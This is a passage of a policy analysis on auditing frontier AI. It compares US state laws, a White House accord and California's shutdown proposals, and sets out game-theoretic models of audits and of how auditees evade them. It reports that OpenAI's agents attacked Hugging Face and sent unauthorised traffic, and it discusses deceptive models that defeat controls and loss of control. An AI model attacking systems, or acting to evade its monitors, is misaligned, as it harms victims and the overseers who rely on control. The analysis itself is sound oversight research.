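The table compares four state laws, the accord six companies signed at the White House in September 2026, and the changes California officials proposed in November. "Developer only" means the instrument gives nobody outside the company the power to stop a system.

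| Instrument | Who sets the standard | Who picks the auditor | Who receives the report | Who can stop a system | Penalty | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **SB 53** (California) | Developer, in its own framework | No audit required | The public; incident reports go to the state | Developer only | Up to $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
| **RAISE Act** (New York) | Developer, in more detail | No audit required | The public; incident reports go to a new state office | Developer only | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | January 2027 |
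| **SB 813** (California) | State, for the auditors it recognises | Developer, if it wants an audit | Developer; the state gets a yearly report on the auditor's methods | Developer only | Auditor can lose state recognition | Criteria due May 2027 |
| **AB 1405** (California) | State, for auditors' conduct | Developer | Developer | Developer only | Removal from the register and referral to the attorney general | Register due December 2027; compulsory from January 2029 |
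| **White House Accord** | Developer, with shared good practice | Developer | A committee of the developer's board | Developer only | None | September 2026 |
| **California's proposals** | State | Possibly the state | State, without redactions | State, in an emergency | Auditor can lose its licence | Needs legislation |

### Disclosure in California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, relies on disclosure. Its main duties fall on developers that earn more than $500 million a year and train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the EU's threshold. These companies must publish a safety framework and comply with it. They must also publish a report on each new frontier model and tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about critical safety incidents.

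The state can enforce a developer's framework because the developer has a duty to comply with it. If the developer of Larch, the fictional model, had promised in its framework to test every model for hacking ability and then skipped the test, the attorney general could sue. But the developer writes the framework and can change it by publishing a new version with a justification. A company with a weak framework faces little risk of enforcement as long as it complies.

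The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* presents SB 53 as a response to an "evidence dilemma". Regulating a fast-moving technology too early may entrench rules that don't work, but waiting may expose the public to serious harm. Disclosure under the law is meant to give officials evidence for better rules later. How much evidence they get will depend on how California implements the law, such as how detailed it requires a framework to be and how officials sort urgent incident reports from minor ones.

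New York's RAISE Act uses the same thresholds for size and computing power. It requires companies to describe their safety measures "in detail", whereas California asks for their "approach". Companies must report critical incidents within 72 hours, or within 24 if someone is at imminent risk of death or serious injury. A new developer-funded office in the Department of Financial Services will receive these reports.

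The version that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 was much stronger. It would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and it set maximum penalties of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated the ban out of the law and cut the penalties to a tenth, so the maximum for a first violation is now $1 million, far less than the largest fines available in the EU.

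New York's definition of a critical incident may also exclude some of the events that worried lawmakers in 2026. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury. Deceptive behaviour that defeats the developer's controls also counts, but only if it happens outside an evaluation and increases catastrophic risk. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation, and no injuries were reported, so a developer could argue that it did not have to report a similar attack.

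### Optional audits and registered auditors

California lawmakers twice considered mandatory audits before settling on optional ones. SB 1047, an earlier safety bill, would have required an outside audit every year (LegiPlex), but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. A draft of SB 53 would have required independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement to address opponents' concerns, according to the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

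SB 813, which Governor Newsom signed on September 9, 2026, lets California recognise auditors as independent verification organisations (IVOs). The office of the law's author, Sen. Jerry McNerney, calls it a "voluntary flexible framework", and no developer has to hire an IVO. The state's Government Operations Agency will decide which auditors qualify, based on their technical expertise, their methods and how they manage conflicts of interest. It can later withdraw recognition, for example if an auditor misrepresents its findings or lets its cybersecurity lapse.

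The statute, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), lets an IVO charge the company it assesses, as long as the fee is a reasonable market rate and doesn't depend on the result. The IVO must also have no "operational or management dependence" on the company. The EU's Code of Practice uses almost the same phrase but also rules out financial dependence, which SB 813 handles through its rules on fees and conflicts of interest. The ban on result-based fees stops a developer from paying extra for a clean report, but the developer can still hire a different IVO the next year, which was the weakness in Gujarat's old system.

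Each IVO must report annually to the agency and the legislature on its methods, governance and funding, but need not include its findings about any particular company. California may therefore learn very little about the models its recognised auditors examine.

AB 1405, signed on the same day, covers a wider group of auditors. From January 2029, nobody may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" in California without registering. A covered audit checks the internal controls or processes that a company needs to comply with state law. Checking whether Larch's developer followed its published framework would probably count, because SB 53 requires the developer to follow it. Testing how well Larch can hack probably would not count, so evaluators such as METR could do much of their present work without registering.

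Auditors must also meet independence rules. According to a law firm's guide to the two statutes, published on Mondaq, they cannot evaluate their own earlier work or assign anyone who was responsible for the subject of the audit at the client within the past 12 months. Their reports must state the limits of the audit, any faults they found and how to fix them. Anyone can report a registered auditor for misconduct.

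The rules are looser for auditors who want to work for a client afterwards. An earlier version of the bill would have made them wait 12 months before working for a company they had audited. According to the official digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the final law forbids them to seek or accept such a job only while they are taking part in the audit. An auditor could therefore write a lenient report and apply for a job with the client as soon as the audit ends.

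Nine days after signing both laws, Newsom brought their deadlines forward. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) gives the agency until May 1, 2027, to publish the criteria for IVOs, eight months earlier than the statute required. The register of auditors must open by December 1, 2027, about a year ahead of its original deadline, but the order cannot make developers use either system.

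### How an audit can affect a lawsuit

SB 813's main legal incentive for a developer to get an audit is a single sentence about lawsuits over harm from AI systems. Under it, the fact that an audit "has been performed" under a standard identified through the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case.

Suppose criminals use Larch to shut down a hospital's computers, and the hospital sues Larch's developer. The developer could show the court a recent audit as evidence that it had taken reasonable care. The court would have to treat the audit as relevant, but could still find the developer liable. It might ask whether the auditor had examined the filter the criminals got around, or whether the developer had changed the filter since the audit. Mondaq notes that the exact meaning of the clause is unclear, though it suggests courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor.

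The report could also help the hospital. If the auditor had warned that the filter was weak and the developer had launched anyway, the hospital's lawyers would want to show the court that warning. SB 813 does not make a company liable solely because it failed to meet a standard, so the hospital would still need to prove its case under ordinary law. A developer that expects a critical report might therefore prefer a narrow audit or no audit at all.

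The incentive is also small when liability is small. In the earlier example of a flawed model, the expected harm to others was 200, but the company expected to pay only 10 of that. An audit that halved its expected damages would save the company 5, so it wouldn't pay more than 5 for the audit just to reduce those damages.

A larger legal benefit for buying an audit could encourage companies to release flawed models. Suppose stricter courts made the company pay three-quarters of the harm. It would expect to pay 150, so it would do better to wait. But if buying an audit halved its damages regardless of the findings, it would expect to pay 75 and could release the flawed model at a profit. SB 813's cautious wording avoids this result by letting a court give a careless audit little weight, but it also makes the reward for a good audit hard to predict.

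Frontier developers now face a real risk of being sued. In November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over cyberattacks by its agents. Investors might start rewarding companies for audits before courts do. Mondaq advises investors to check whether a company has been audited, what the auditor found and whether the company fixed any problems.

### California's proposals for compulsory oversight

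Newsom's order also asked state officials and outside experts to consider stronger measures: placing IVOs inside large developers, having independent bodies verify the companies' safety documents, requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models, and making companies report more incidents in which they lose control of a model.

The resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, recommends a much larger role for the state. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state would set baseline standards for AI companies and require independent testing and verification during training, development and deployment. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, citing Anadolu Agency, adds that licensed auditors would turn the standards into test procedures and give regulators their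 unredacted findings.

That last change matters because a developer can currently remove much of the evidence from a public report, as Anthropic did with METR's assessment of automated research. If California adopted the proposal, the public might still see a redacted version, but a state official could read the original and decide whether to act.

The plan would also let California officials order a developer to halt a model at once if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing human control. The order would stay in force while a court reviewed it, although the developer could ask the court to suspend it. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the danger and lift the order once the danger passed. The Office of Emergency Services would then investigate what went wrong.

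CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* describes the shutdown power as a backstop for when a company refuses to contain its own system. Developers would first have to show that they could shut their models down. Even with a working switch, neither the company nor the state could recall a model once the company had published its weights for anyone to copy.

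CalMatters lists several other recommendations. Companies would have 48 hours to report critical incidents, down from 15 days. Whistleblower protection would extend to contractors and former employees. Developers would disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI research, and the state could limit recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs its own successor without human input. The report also suggests that officials consider assigning auditors to companies, which would remove one of the main ways companies can now influence their auditors.

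None of this is law. Legislators could introduce bills from December 7, and the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, promised to move quickly on incident reporting and "real shutdown authority". Anthropic said it was encouraged that the report had advanced the discussion of independent evaluation. Public opinion may help, since about three in four Californians said in a Carnegie Endowment survey that spring that the government should require testing of advanced models. But the state has twice retreated from compulsory audits, and public support for testing doesn't settle who pays for the tests or who can stop a launch.

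### Voluntary commitments at federal level

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is one page long. President Trump signed it on September 29, 2026, with executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. National Law Review sets out its four layers:

- The company monitors what its models can do, and whether they behave as intended, during training and deployment.
- An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
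- An external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls independently.
- An independent committee of the board receives the reports of both groups and ensures that the company acts on them.

This closely resembles the three lines of oversight that banks use, with an outside auditor added. Most of the frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored promised little on internal audit or board-level oversight, so a company that fully carried out the accord would have better governance than those frameworks provide for.

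The accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding". It doesn't set tests that auditors must run, define who counts as independent, or require companies to publish the results. No agency checks whether companies comply. According to National Law Review, the accord may matter most as a model for legislation, and its text leaves open the possibility of turning its steps into law. Unless that happens, auditors can't take a complaint further than the board committee.

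Federal testing also depends on developers' consent. In August 2024, the American safety institute, later renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that let it test major new models before and after release. The agreements gave its staff access to the models but no power to block a release. Tam also classifies a newer framework for government cybersecurity evaluations as voluntary.

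Requiring a government test would not necessarily give the government control over a model's release. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposed framework that would require CAISI to evaluate models before release. But CAISI could not block deployment, and a developer could launch if CAISI missed its deadline. If the deadline were six weeks and a thorough test took eight, the developer could release the model two weeks before the results arrived. The rule would therefore be weak if the government had too few testers.

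The institute also questions whether federal law should rely on a new market of private assessors. It suggests that government assessors could be faster, since there are about five frontier companies to examine. The small number makes this more plausible, but the government would still have to compete with developers and evaluators for the same people.

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), a bill from Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, has drawn the most attention in Congress. It would place outside evaluators inside frontier companies, and OpenAI supports it. A law could settle points that the companies now negotiate themselves, such as what embedded evaluators may see and publish. Ted Lieu, a Democrat who co-chairs the House AI caucus, called for a committee vote in September, but by late November the bill had not become law. If Congress doesn't pass it before the new Congress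 meets in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

The federal government may also try to weaken state laws before replacing them. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflict with a "minimally burdensome" national policy, and the department set up a task force the next month. Opponents could argue that disclosure laws force companies to speak or that differing state rules burden trade between states. If a challenge to SB 53 or the RAISE Act succeeded, developers could keep publishing their frameworks, but the state could no longer punish them for violating them.

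### Who has to act when an auditor finds a fault

These instruments use three designs: disclosure alone, an optional audit with a legal benefit, and a compulsory audit. The designs differ most when someone finds a problem that the developer does not want to fix.

Suppose Larch's developer loosened a filter without running a test that its framework requires. If disclosure is the only requirement, there may be no auditor to notice. An employee or an outside researcher would have to spot the missing test, and the attorney general would then have to prove a violation. The company could carry on in the meantime. This design burdens companies less than the alternatives do, and it leaves most of the work of finding and proving violations to the people with the least information.

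An optional audit may allow a specialist to find a missing test much sooner. AB 1405 requires the auditor to describe the fault and a remedy, but the report goes to the developer, which decides what to do. If the developer does nothing and someone is harmed, that person must sue. The companies most likely to buy an audit are those that expect to do well in it, so the public may learn least about the companies that most need checking.

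Illinois's SB 315 removes that choice by requiring large developers to have an independent audit of their compliance every year from 2028. The auditor would probably find a skipped test if the law or the company's framework required that test, but somebody must still order the company to repair the filter. The auditor may also find nothing wrong if the company correctly followed a poor procedure, and an annual audit could come months after the filter changed.

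California's emergency proposal would shift the burden furthest onto the company. In most of these arrangements, the company keeps operating until an official or an injured person wins a case. Under a shutdown order, the company would have to stop the model first and then persuade a court to let it restart. This would protect the public if officials are right, but if they are wrong, customers would lose a model they depend on and the developer would bear the cost of the delay. The evidence required and the speed of the court therefore matter a great deal. The order would not be available for a missed test that threatened no catastrophe.

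### Capture and barriers to entry

The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital rights group, has warned of two ways an audit system could end up serving the industry. Regulators or auditors could come to favour the companies they oversee (known as capture). The rules could also become what CDT calls "regulatory moats", costs that large companies can easily pay but smaller rivals cannot. Broadband Breakfast reports that CDT also thinks industry proposals focus too much on catastrophic risk and may miss harms to civil rights.

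The investigation of OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face gives some idea of audit costs. According to The Next Web (2026), the investigators planned for two days but needed six. They used about $400,000 worth of access to OpenAI's models, mostly to read agents' messages, which OpenAI provided free. That sum is 0.08% of annual revenue for a company earning $500 million, but 20% for a start-up earning $2 million. It excludes salaries and comes from a single unusual investigation, so a routine audit could cost much less or much more.

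Supporters can answer that the main duties in SB 53 and the RAISE Act apply only to companies above a revenue threshold, which spares small developers, at least for now. SB 813 also directs California's agency to avoid duplicate work by accepting suitable audits that companies have already had. These provisions weaken the objection about small AI developers, although California's proposed surcharge on auditors' fees, which would fund public computing, would raise costs.

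Barriers to entry may be a bigger problem among auditors. To register under AB 1405, a firm must have written procedures that refer to recognised standards, and it must keep its records for at least ten years. Large accounting firms already do this kind of work, but a five-person group that is very good at finding hidden aims in models would have to set up much of it from scratch. The law also exempts licensed accountants from some of its independence and reporting rules if they meet certain conditions, presumably because their profession has its own rules.

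Supporters respond to the concern about capture by arguing that the alternative is worse. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, worries that companies will run tests mainly to reassure the public, and argues that strong legal requirements can prevent this (Jefferson Public Radio). Omidyar Network (2026), a philanthropic organisation that backed both California bills, called them a "thoughtful and durable framework". In response to the complaint about civil rights, the experts who advised Newsom say they expect a system of qualified auditors for catastrophic risks to make it easier to check for other harms later.

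Compulsory audits can still become a formality, as CDT's own analysts warn, so whether Bauer-Kahan's reply holds depends on what the law requires. A law that required developers only to hire a registered auditor would encourage them to buy the cheapest acceptable report. That would be less likely if the state chose the auditor and could read the full findings. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists suggests that evaluators could also share their results so that competing evaluators can judge the quality of the work.

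None of these measures removes the industry's influence on the standards. SB 813 requires the working groups that help identify standards to include engineers from competing AI companies alongside safety experts. The engineers' knowledge is hard to replace, and rival companies may expose one another's self-serving arguments, but they may also share an interest in tests that all of them can pass.

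The same small group of specialists also moves between the layers of oversight. The Carnegie Endowment's report on carrying out SB 53 discloses where its contributors went after finishing their work on it. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar is now Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. Dean Ball, who advised on the report, is at OpenAI. Michael Chen moved to the California Office of Emergency Services, which receives developers' incident reports. Because the group is small, rules about who may work for whom, and how soon, will affect a large share of the people able to do the job. These moves don't show that anyone's advice was biased, and the state needs people like Chen.

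## How do developers, auditors and regulators respond to one another?

Developers, auditors and regulators adjust to what they expect from one another. A developer has more reason to follow its own safety framework if it expects a thorough audit. Auditors who expect to find no problems, however, have less reason to search thoroughly. A rule aimed at one group can therefore have its main effect on another.

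Game theory is the study of such situations, in which each player's best choice depends on what the others do. Most game-theoretic work on AI oversight uses simple models rather than data from real audits.

### The inspection game

Suppose the developer of Larch, the fictional model, is about to release a new version. It can run every safety test it promised, or skip some and save time worth 10. If an auditor catches it skipping tests, it faces a penalty of 50. The auditor can review the release carefully, which takes effort worth 1, or approve it without careful review. Careful review detects skipped tests 80% of the time, and the auditor gains 5 for each detection. Neither side knows what the other has chosen.

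| | Auditor makes an effort | Auditor does not |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer cuts corners** | Developer: 10 − (0.8 × 50) = −30; auditor: (0.8 × 5) − 1 = 3 | Developer: 10; auditor: 0 |
| **Developer complies** | Developer: 0; auditor: −1 | Developer: 0; auditor: 0 |

If the auditor always made an effort, the developer would comply. The auditor would then have no reason to keep making an effort, but if it stopped, the developer would start cutting corners and the auditor would have a reason to look again. No pair of fixed choices is therefore stable. In the only stable outcome, called the equilibrium, both sides are unpredictable. The auditor makes an effort, and the developer complies, just often enough that neither can gain by changing course.

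On average, the developer neither gains nor loses by cutting corners when the expected penalty equals the time saved. If the auditor makes an effort with probability *p*, the expected penalty is *p* × 0.8 × 50, which equals the time saved, 10, when *p* is 0.25. In general, the developer breaks even when *p* = *g*/(*dF*), where *g* is the developer's gain from cutting corners, *d* is the chance of detection when the auditor makes an effort, and *F* is the penalty.

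The auditor's calculation works the same way. If the developer cuts corners with probability *q*, effort earns the auditor *q* × 0.8 × 5 on average, which equals the cost of 1 when *q* is also 0.25. In general, the reward and cost balance when *q* = *c*/(*dR*), where *c* is the cost of effort and *R* is the reward for a detection.

If the government doubles the penalty to 100, the auditor's probability of making an effort falls to 0.125, but the developer still cuts corners a quarter of the time. This is because the penalty appears only in the formula for the auditor's effort. A heavier penalty would make the developer more careful at first, but the auditor would then find less and make less effort until corner-cutting was worthwhile again. Doubling the auditor's reward instead halves the probability of corner-cutting to 0.125 and leaves the auditor's probability of making an effort at 0.25.

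The heavier penalty even makes matters slightly worse, raising the share of releases with undetected corner-cutting from 20% to 22.5%. The auditor catches violations in only 2.5% of releases, down from 5%, so officials who counted only detected violations might conclude that the penalty had worked.

The political scientist George Tsebelis made this argument in 1989, using police and speeding drivers as an example. He criticised analysts who treated a thinking opponent like the weather, which doesn't change in response to anyone's plans.

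His result depends on the auditor keeping none of the penalty, because otherwise a larger penalty would also increase the auditor's reward. It also applies only if the penalty is big enough for constant auditing to deter the developer. Under California's SB 53, the maximum is $1 million per violation. If an audit had an 80% chance of detecting a violation, a developer that saved more than $800,000 from it would expect to gain even if an auditor examined every release, unless it also feared lawsuits or bad publicity.

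### Committing in advance

The result also changes if the overseer can commit to a level of effort before the developer decides. Suppose a regulator guarantees thorough audits of a random 26% of releases, whether or not the audits find anything. The developer then gains 10 from cutting corners but faces an expected penalty of 10.4, so it complies every time. With this commitment, a heavier penalty lets the regulator achieve the same result with fewer audits. If the penalty were 100, auditing 13% of releases would be enough.

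A regulator's promise to continue auditing is hard to keep, because audits that deter violations will find none, and somebody will eventually propose cutting the audits to save money. The regulator therefore needs a legal duty, a protected budget or a long contract that makes them hard to stop.

*A Game-Theoretic Framework for AI Governance* (Zhang, Yue and Fang, 2022) models regulation as a game in which a leader commits first and a follower responds. It cites a general result that the leader can do at least as well as in any equilibrium where both sides choose at once. The leader's advantage may not benefit the public. For example, an auditor whose income came from rewards for detections would commit to examining 24% of releases instead of 26%, because the developer would then cut corners every time. The auditor would earn an average of 0.72 per release at 24%, but lose 0.26 at 26%.

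### Gaming a known schedule

A regulator that commits to auditing a quarter of releases must still keep the developer from learning which ones. In *A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring*, Burnat and Davidson (2026) simulated what can happen when the developer finds out.

In their simulation, a company reports one figure in each of 12 rounds. For Larch, it might be the share of an AI agent's forbidden actions that the company's monitoring catches. On audited rounds, the auditor compares the report with the true figure and flags any gap too large to be statistical noise. Burnat and Davidson tested five audit schedules:

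- **One-shot:** a single audit in round 6.
- **Periodic:** an audit every third round.
- **Scheduled random:** four audits on randomly chosen dates, which the company learns in advance.
- **Minimum sample:** periodic audits that also flag any report based on fewer than 500 cases.
- **Escalation:** audits in rounds 5 and 9, followed by an audit every round once the auditor sees a gap of more than four percentage points.

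They paired these with five ways to mislead the auditor. The company could report an old figure, add five percentage points to the true one, or pick the most flattering of five estimates. It could also add five points while cutting its sample from 1,000 cases to 100. Finally, it could report the true figure on audit days and add five points on all other days.

The table shows when each schedule first flagged three of these strategies, averaged over 30 runs.

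| Schedule | Adds five points every time | Adds five points and shrinks the sample | Adds five points only between audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-shot | Round 6 | Never | Never |
| Periodic | Round 3 | Never | Never |
| Scheduled random | Round 2.3 | Never | Never |
| Minimum sample | Round 3 | Round 3 | Never |
| Escalation | Round 5 | Never | Never |

Shrinking the sample works because small samples are noisy. If the true figure is 50% and the company reports 55% based on 1,000 cases, the auditor allows for an error of about three points and flags the report. With 100 cases the allowance is almost ten points, so the same exaggeration passes. Under the escalation schedule the auditor noticed the gap and audited more often, but each new report had the same wide allowance. A minimum sample size solves this, though it would also flag an honest company that had few cases.

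All five audit schedules failed against a company that knew the dates. When Burnat and Davidson kept the random dates secret, the auditor caught the company in every run, whether it exaggerated all the time or tried to guess the dates.

The simulation doesn't show how common these tricks are or which a company would choose, because nobody in it gains or loses anything. Its auditor also knows the true figure on every audited round, which real auditors rarely do. A full audit of a frontier developer would be hard to keep secret, since auditors need passes, accounts and time with staff. Surprise checks of automatically collected logs would probably be easier.

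### Meeting the visible requirement

A developer can also satisfy an auditor without misreporting anything, by doing the work that outsiders can see and cutting back on the rest. Burnat and Davidson (2026) call this proxy compliance in *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*.

In one model, a developer chooses how open its system is to inspection and how much to spend on reducing harm. Business customers buy the system only if its openness reaches a required minimum. Openness beyond that minimum costs the developer money and makes it easier for others to prove that the developer was at fault, so the developer chooses exactly the minimum.

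A developer's spending on safety depends on how likely evidence of harm is to lead to a penalty. Customers can collect such evidence by monitoring the system, but monitoring is worthwhile only if they can act on what they find, for instance by demanding compensation or switching to a rival. A customer that has built its software around one model cannot easily switch, so it monitors less. The regulator then receives less evidence, and the developer spends less on safety.

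In a worked example, the system has a 60% chance of causing harm if the developer does nothing, and society would be best off if the developer removed the whole risk. When switching is expensive and there are no independent audits, the chance of harm is 37%. Cheaper switching reduces it to 27%. Adding strong independent audits reduces it to zero. The developer's visible compliance is the same in all three cases.

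Burnat and Davidson call the last case a combined reform, but the audits account for nearly all of its effect. By their formula, audits less than half as strong would remove the risk in this example, however expensive it was to switch. They chose the numbers for illustration, and harm can fall to zero only because they assume that enough safety work removes the risk entirely. They also warn that an audit counts in the model only if it is truly independent, so an annual review of documents selected by the developer would add little.

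The model includes two other ways to pressure a developer that controls most of the evidence. One is compulsory incident reporting, provided that reports are complete and the regulator follows them up. The other is liability for the harm itself, which does not depend on how much of its system the developer has opened to inspection.

### Regulatory markets

In *Regulatory Markets*, Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Jack Clark of Anthropic propose a new industry of private regulators. Governments would set the outcomes they want, either as numbers, such as a maximum rate of fraudulent transactions, or as principles, such as a reasonably low rate of accidents with self-driving cars. Private regulators, licensed by the government, would work out how to achieve those outcomes, and AI companies would have to buy the services of one of them.

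Besides auditing, these firms could write detailed requirements, monitor companies and penalise violations. Hadfield and Clark also expect them to invent new tools. A private regulator of banks, for example, might build software that continually samples a bank's transactions and tests its AI systems.

*Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), an earlier version of the proposal, would have governments license several regulators in each field so that the regulators compete. To keep its licence, a regulator would have to show that its methods achieve the outcomes the government sets. Hadfield and Clark also hope that private regulators could work across borders, with one country accepting tests that a regulator carried out in another.

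Governments often lack the expertise to write technical rules. Industry bodies have it, but if they wrote the rules, they would also decide questions of value, such as how much risk to accept in return for faster progress, without answering to voters. In a regulatory market, elected governments would decide these questions and specialists would work out the methods. California's SB 813 adopts only part of this model. It recognises private verifiers but doesn't require developers to hire one.

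Competition could also push standards down if companies shopped for lenient regulators, much as polluting plants in Gujarat could choose lenient auditors. The government's main protection is its power to withdraw a regulator's licence, which works only if it can tell that the regulator is failing. Failure is harder to detect when the regulator's job is to prevent rare disasters rather than everyday harms. A government can count fraudulent transactions every month, but a regulator that had ignored a serious risk for five years could have the same clean record as one that had prevented a catastrophe. Clark works for a company that the scheme would regulate, though the proposal would give that company new obligations.

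### Paying regulators who find nothing

*Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) uses a model to work out how a government should pay these private regulators. Each regulator first decides whether to invest in good tests. Good tests reduce its profit by 1 and catch an unsafe company 60% of the time, while a regulator that doesn't invest catches nobody. Companies see this choice before deciding how to behave, and they can always be safe, always be unsafe, or be safe only when their regulator has good tests.

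In a model of 50 companies and 50 regulators, both tend to copy their more successful peers and occasionally try something new. Unsafe companies work faster than safe ones, 1.5 times as fast in the main example, so they are more likely to win a valuable race to market. They also have a 60% chance of causing a disaster that wipes out their gains. A regulator that catches an unsafe company slows it to half the speed of a safe one.

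Bova and colleagues first modelled a bounty of 1.2 for each unsafe company that a regulator catches. Regulators give up on good tests under this bounty, although it seems efficient because the government pays only for results. Once a regulator has invested in good tests, its companies behave safely and it has nobody to catch. It is left with a loss of 1, while a regulator that did not invest breaks even. When regulators stop investing, the companies become unsafe again.

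A government bounty of 1.2 for each unsafe company caught would be too small even if companies were always unsafe, since a 60% chance of earning it is worth only 0.72. A larger bounty would not solve the main problem, which is that a regulator earns nothing from companies that act safely whenever the regulator is able to catch them.

The alternative is to pay every regulator 1.2 in advance and take the money back if the government discovers that the regulator missed an unsafe company. Bova and colleagues call this a vigilant incentive. Good tests cost a regulator 1. When companies behave only under a capable regulator, one that invests in good tests now keeps its payment and makes 0.2, while one that doesn't invest loses the payment and makes nothing. Investing is worthwhile only if the payment exceeds the cost of the tests.

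Vigilant incentives made companies much safer in what Bova and colleagues call the dilemma zone, where companies gain by being reckless but society would prefer them to be careful. The incentives did not eliminate recklessness, because some companies drifted into always being safe, which let their regulators grow complacent, and unsafe behaviour then returned.

Bova and colleagues also compared this market with a government that regulates companies directly and catches just as many violations. The government prevented more recklessness and eliminated it in the dilemma zone. But it slowed companies down when the risk was so low that society would have preferred speed. The market did this less, because its regulators stopped investing when they couldn't change how companies behaved. Bova and colleagues therefore judge the market better at balancing safety and speed when the government is unsure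 how dangerous the technology is.

That advantage is smaller for systems that could badly harm outsiders. Bova and colleagues found that when such harms are large enough, excessive regulation is no longer an important concern. Direct regulation would then look better than in their main comparison, provided a government could match the skill of private specialists.

Vigilant incentives also depend on the government finding out what a regulator missed. The European Commission has admitted that it learned of some AI incidents from the press. A government in that position could take money back only after someone else had exposed the failure, and a regulator that expected such exposure to be rare could keep the payment while doing little work. The model also leaves out bribery and collusion, although Bova and colleagues warn that the rewards for being first to market might outweigh anything a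 government could pay.

### Users who can judge the regulator

Users can also discipline a regulator by refusing to use AI systems that it has not properly checked. *Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024) models how users decide whether to trust and adopt AI, developers decide whether to follow safety rules, and regulators decide whether to enforce them.

In the basic version, a regulator receives 4 whenever someone adopts an AI system, for example through a tax on sales. It gets this money whether or not it enforces the rules, and enforcement costs extra, so it never enforces them. Heavier punishments for developers make no difference, because no regulator imposes them.

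Rewarding regulators for catching unsafe developers helps to some extent, but it can produce a cycle like the one in the inspection game. When unsafe developers appear, regulators start enforcing the rules, and developers become safe. Regulators then have little incentive to keep enforcing the rules because there are few unsafe developers left to catch. They stop, and unsafe developers return.

Alalawi and colleagues then let users see each regulator's reputation and adopt AI only if the regulator enforces the rules. A regulator that doesn't enforce them now loses its income. If all developers comply, a regulator gains by enforcing the rules as long as 4 times the share of users willing to adopt AI on these terms exceeds the cost of enforcement. If enforcement costs 0.5, more than one user in eight must be willing, but if it costs 5, the regulator loses by enforcing even when every user is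 willing.

Developers need a larger share of such users before they will comply. Safety costs them 0.5 and the punishment is 1.5, so more than a third of users must be willing to adopt, even if every regulator enforces the rules. In simulations with cheap enforcement, users settled on trust, developers on safe development and regulators on honest regulation. When enforcement was expensive, discerning users were not enough to produce this outcome. Their waiting for checks that regulators could not afford could even reduce the use of AI that would have benefited them despite being unsafe.

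Checking frontier AI is expensive, so the second case may be more realistic. Alalawi and colleagues suggest that governments subsidise promising evaluators, build their own expertise, and register models so that users can tell which evaluation applies to which system. But careful users can protect only themselves. The victims of a cyberattack may never have used the model that carried it out, and the model's users might be happy with it.

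In *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (2025), Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues had language models play the three roles with the same payoffs. In single games, letting users judge the regulator made agents based on OpenAI's GPT-4o more trusting and more compliant, but had the opposite effect on agents based on Mistral Large, from the French company Mistral. When the same three agents played ten rounds under this arrangement, there was little trust with either model. These differences suggest that the results reflect the two models, which are now old, more than how people or institutions would behave.

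### What the models assume

These models are useful for finding easily missed ways a sensible-looking rule could backfire. For example, paying only for detected faults discourages good inspectors, and a heavier fine can make auditors less careful. The models are much less useful for predicting how large such effects would be. None bases its payoffs on the behaviour of frontier developers, and changing the numbers can reverse the result, as changing the cost of enforcement does in Alalawi and colleagues' model.

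They also assume that the players know what they stand to gain and lose. A frontier developer may not know what a month's lead over its rivals is worth, or how a court would calculate damages for a new kind of accident. If it overestimates the value of the lead, it may cut corners despite a penalty that should have deterred it.

In most of the models, everyone also agrees on what counts as a violation. That assumption is reasonable when a developer promised a test and did not run it, but less so for judgements such as whether Anthropic's AI models had crossed an early warning threshold, on which METR and Anthropic disagreed in good faith. Paying METR for each fault it found, or taking money back for each one it missed, would require somebody to decide who was right.

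The hardest problem for the game-theoretic models is ignorance that developers and auditors share. The inspection game assumes that the developer knows when it is cutting corners and that the auditor knows what to look for. But engineers at OpenAI saw some of their agents' unauthorised traffic for weeks without understanding what it meant. A developer cannot be deterred from a mistake it doesn't know it is making, and an auditor with the same blind spot will not catch it.

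In the inspection game, the auditor's ignorance alone can make oversight fail. If the chance of detection in the earlier example falls from 80% to below 20%, the expected penalty is less than 10 even when the auditor examines every release, and effort costs the auditor more than it could earn. The auditor therefore stops trying, and the developer always cuts corners. At that point, research into better tests would help more than a modest increase in the penalty or the reward.

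### Responsive regulation

In their 1992 book *Responsive Regulation*, Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite argued instead that regulators should usually begin with persuasion and become tougher only if a company does not cooperate. They pictured the options as a pyramid. Most cases stay at the wide base, where the regulator advises and persuades. The next levels are warnings, then civil and criminal penalties, and the top level is the suspension or loss of a licence. If the company starts to cooperate, the regulator moves back down.

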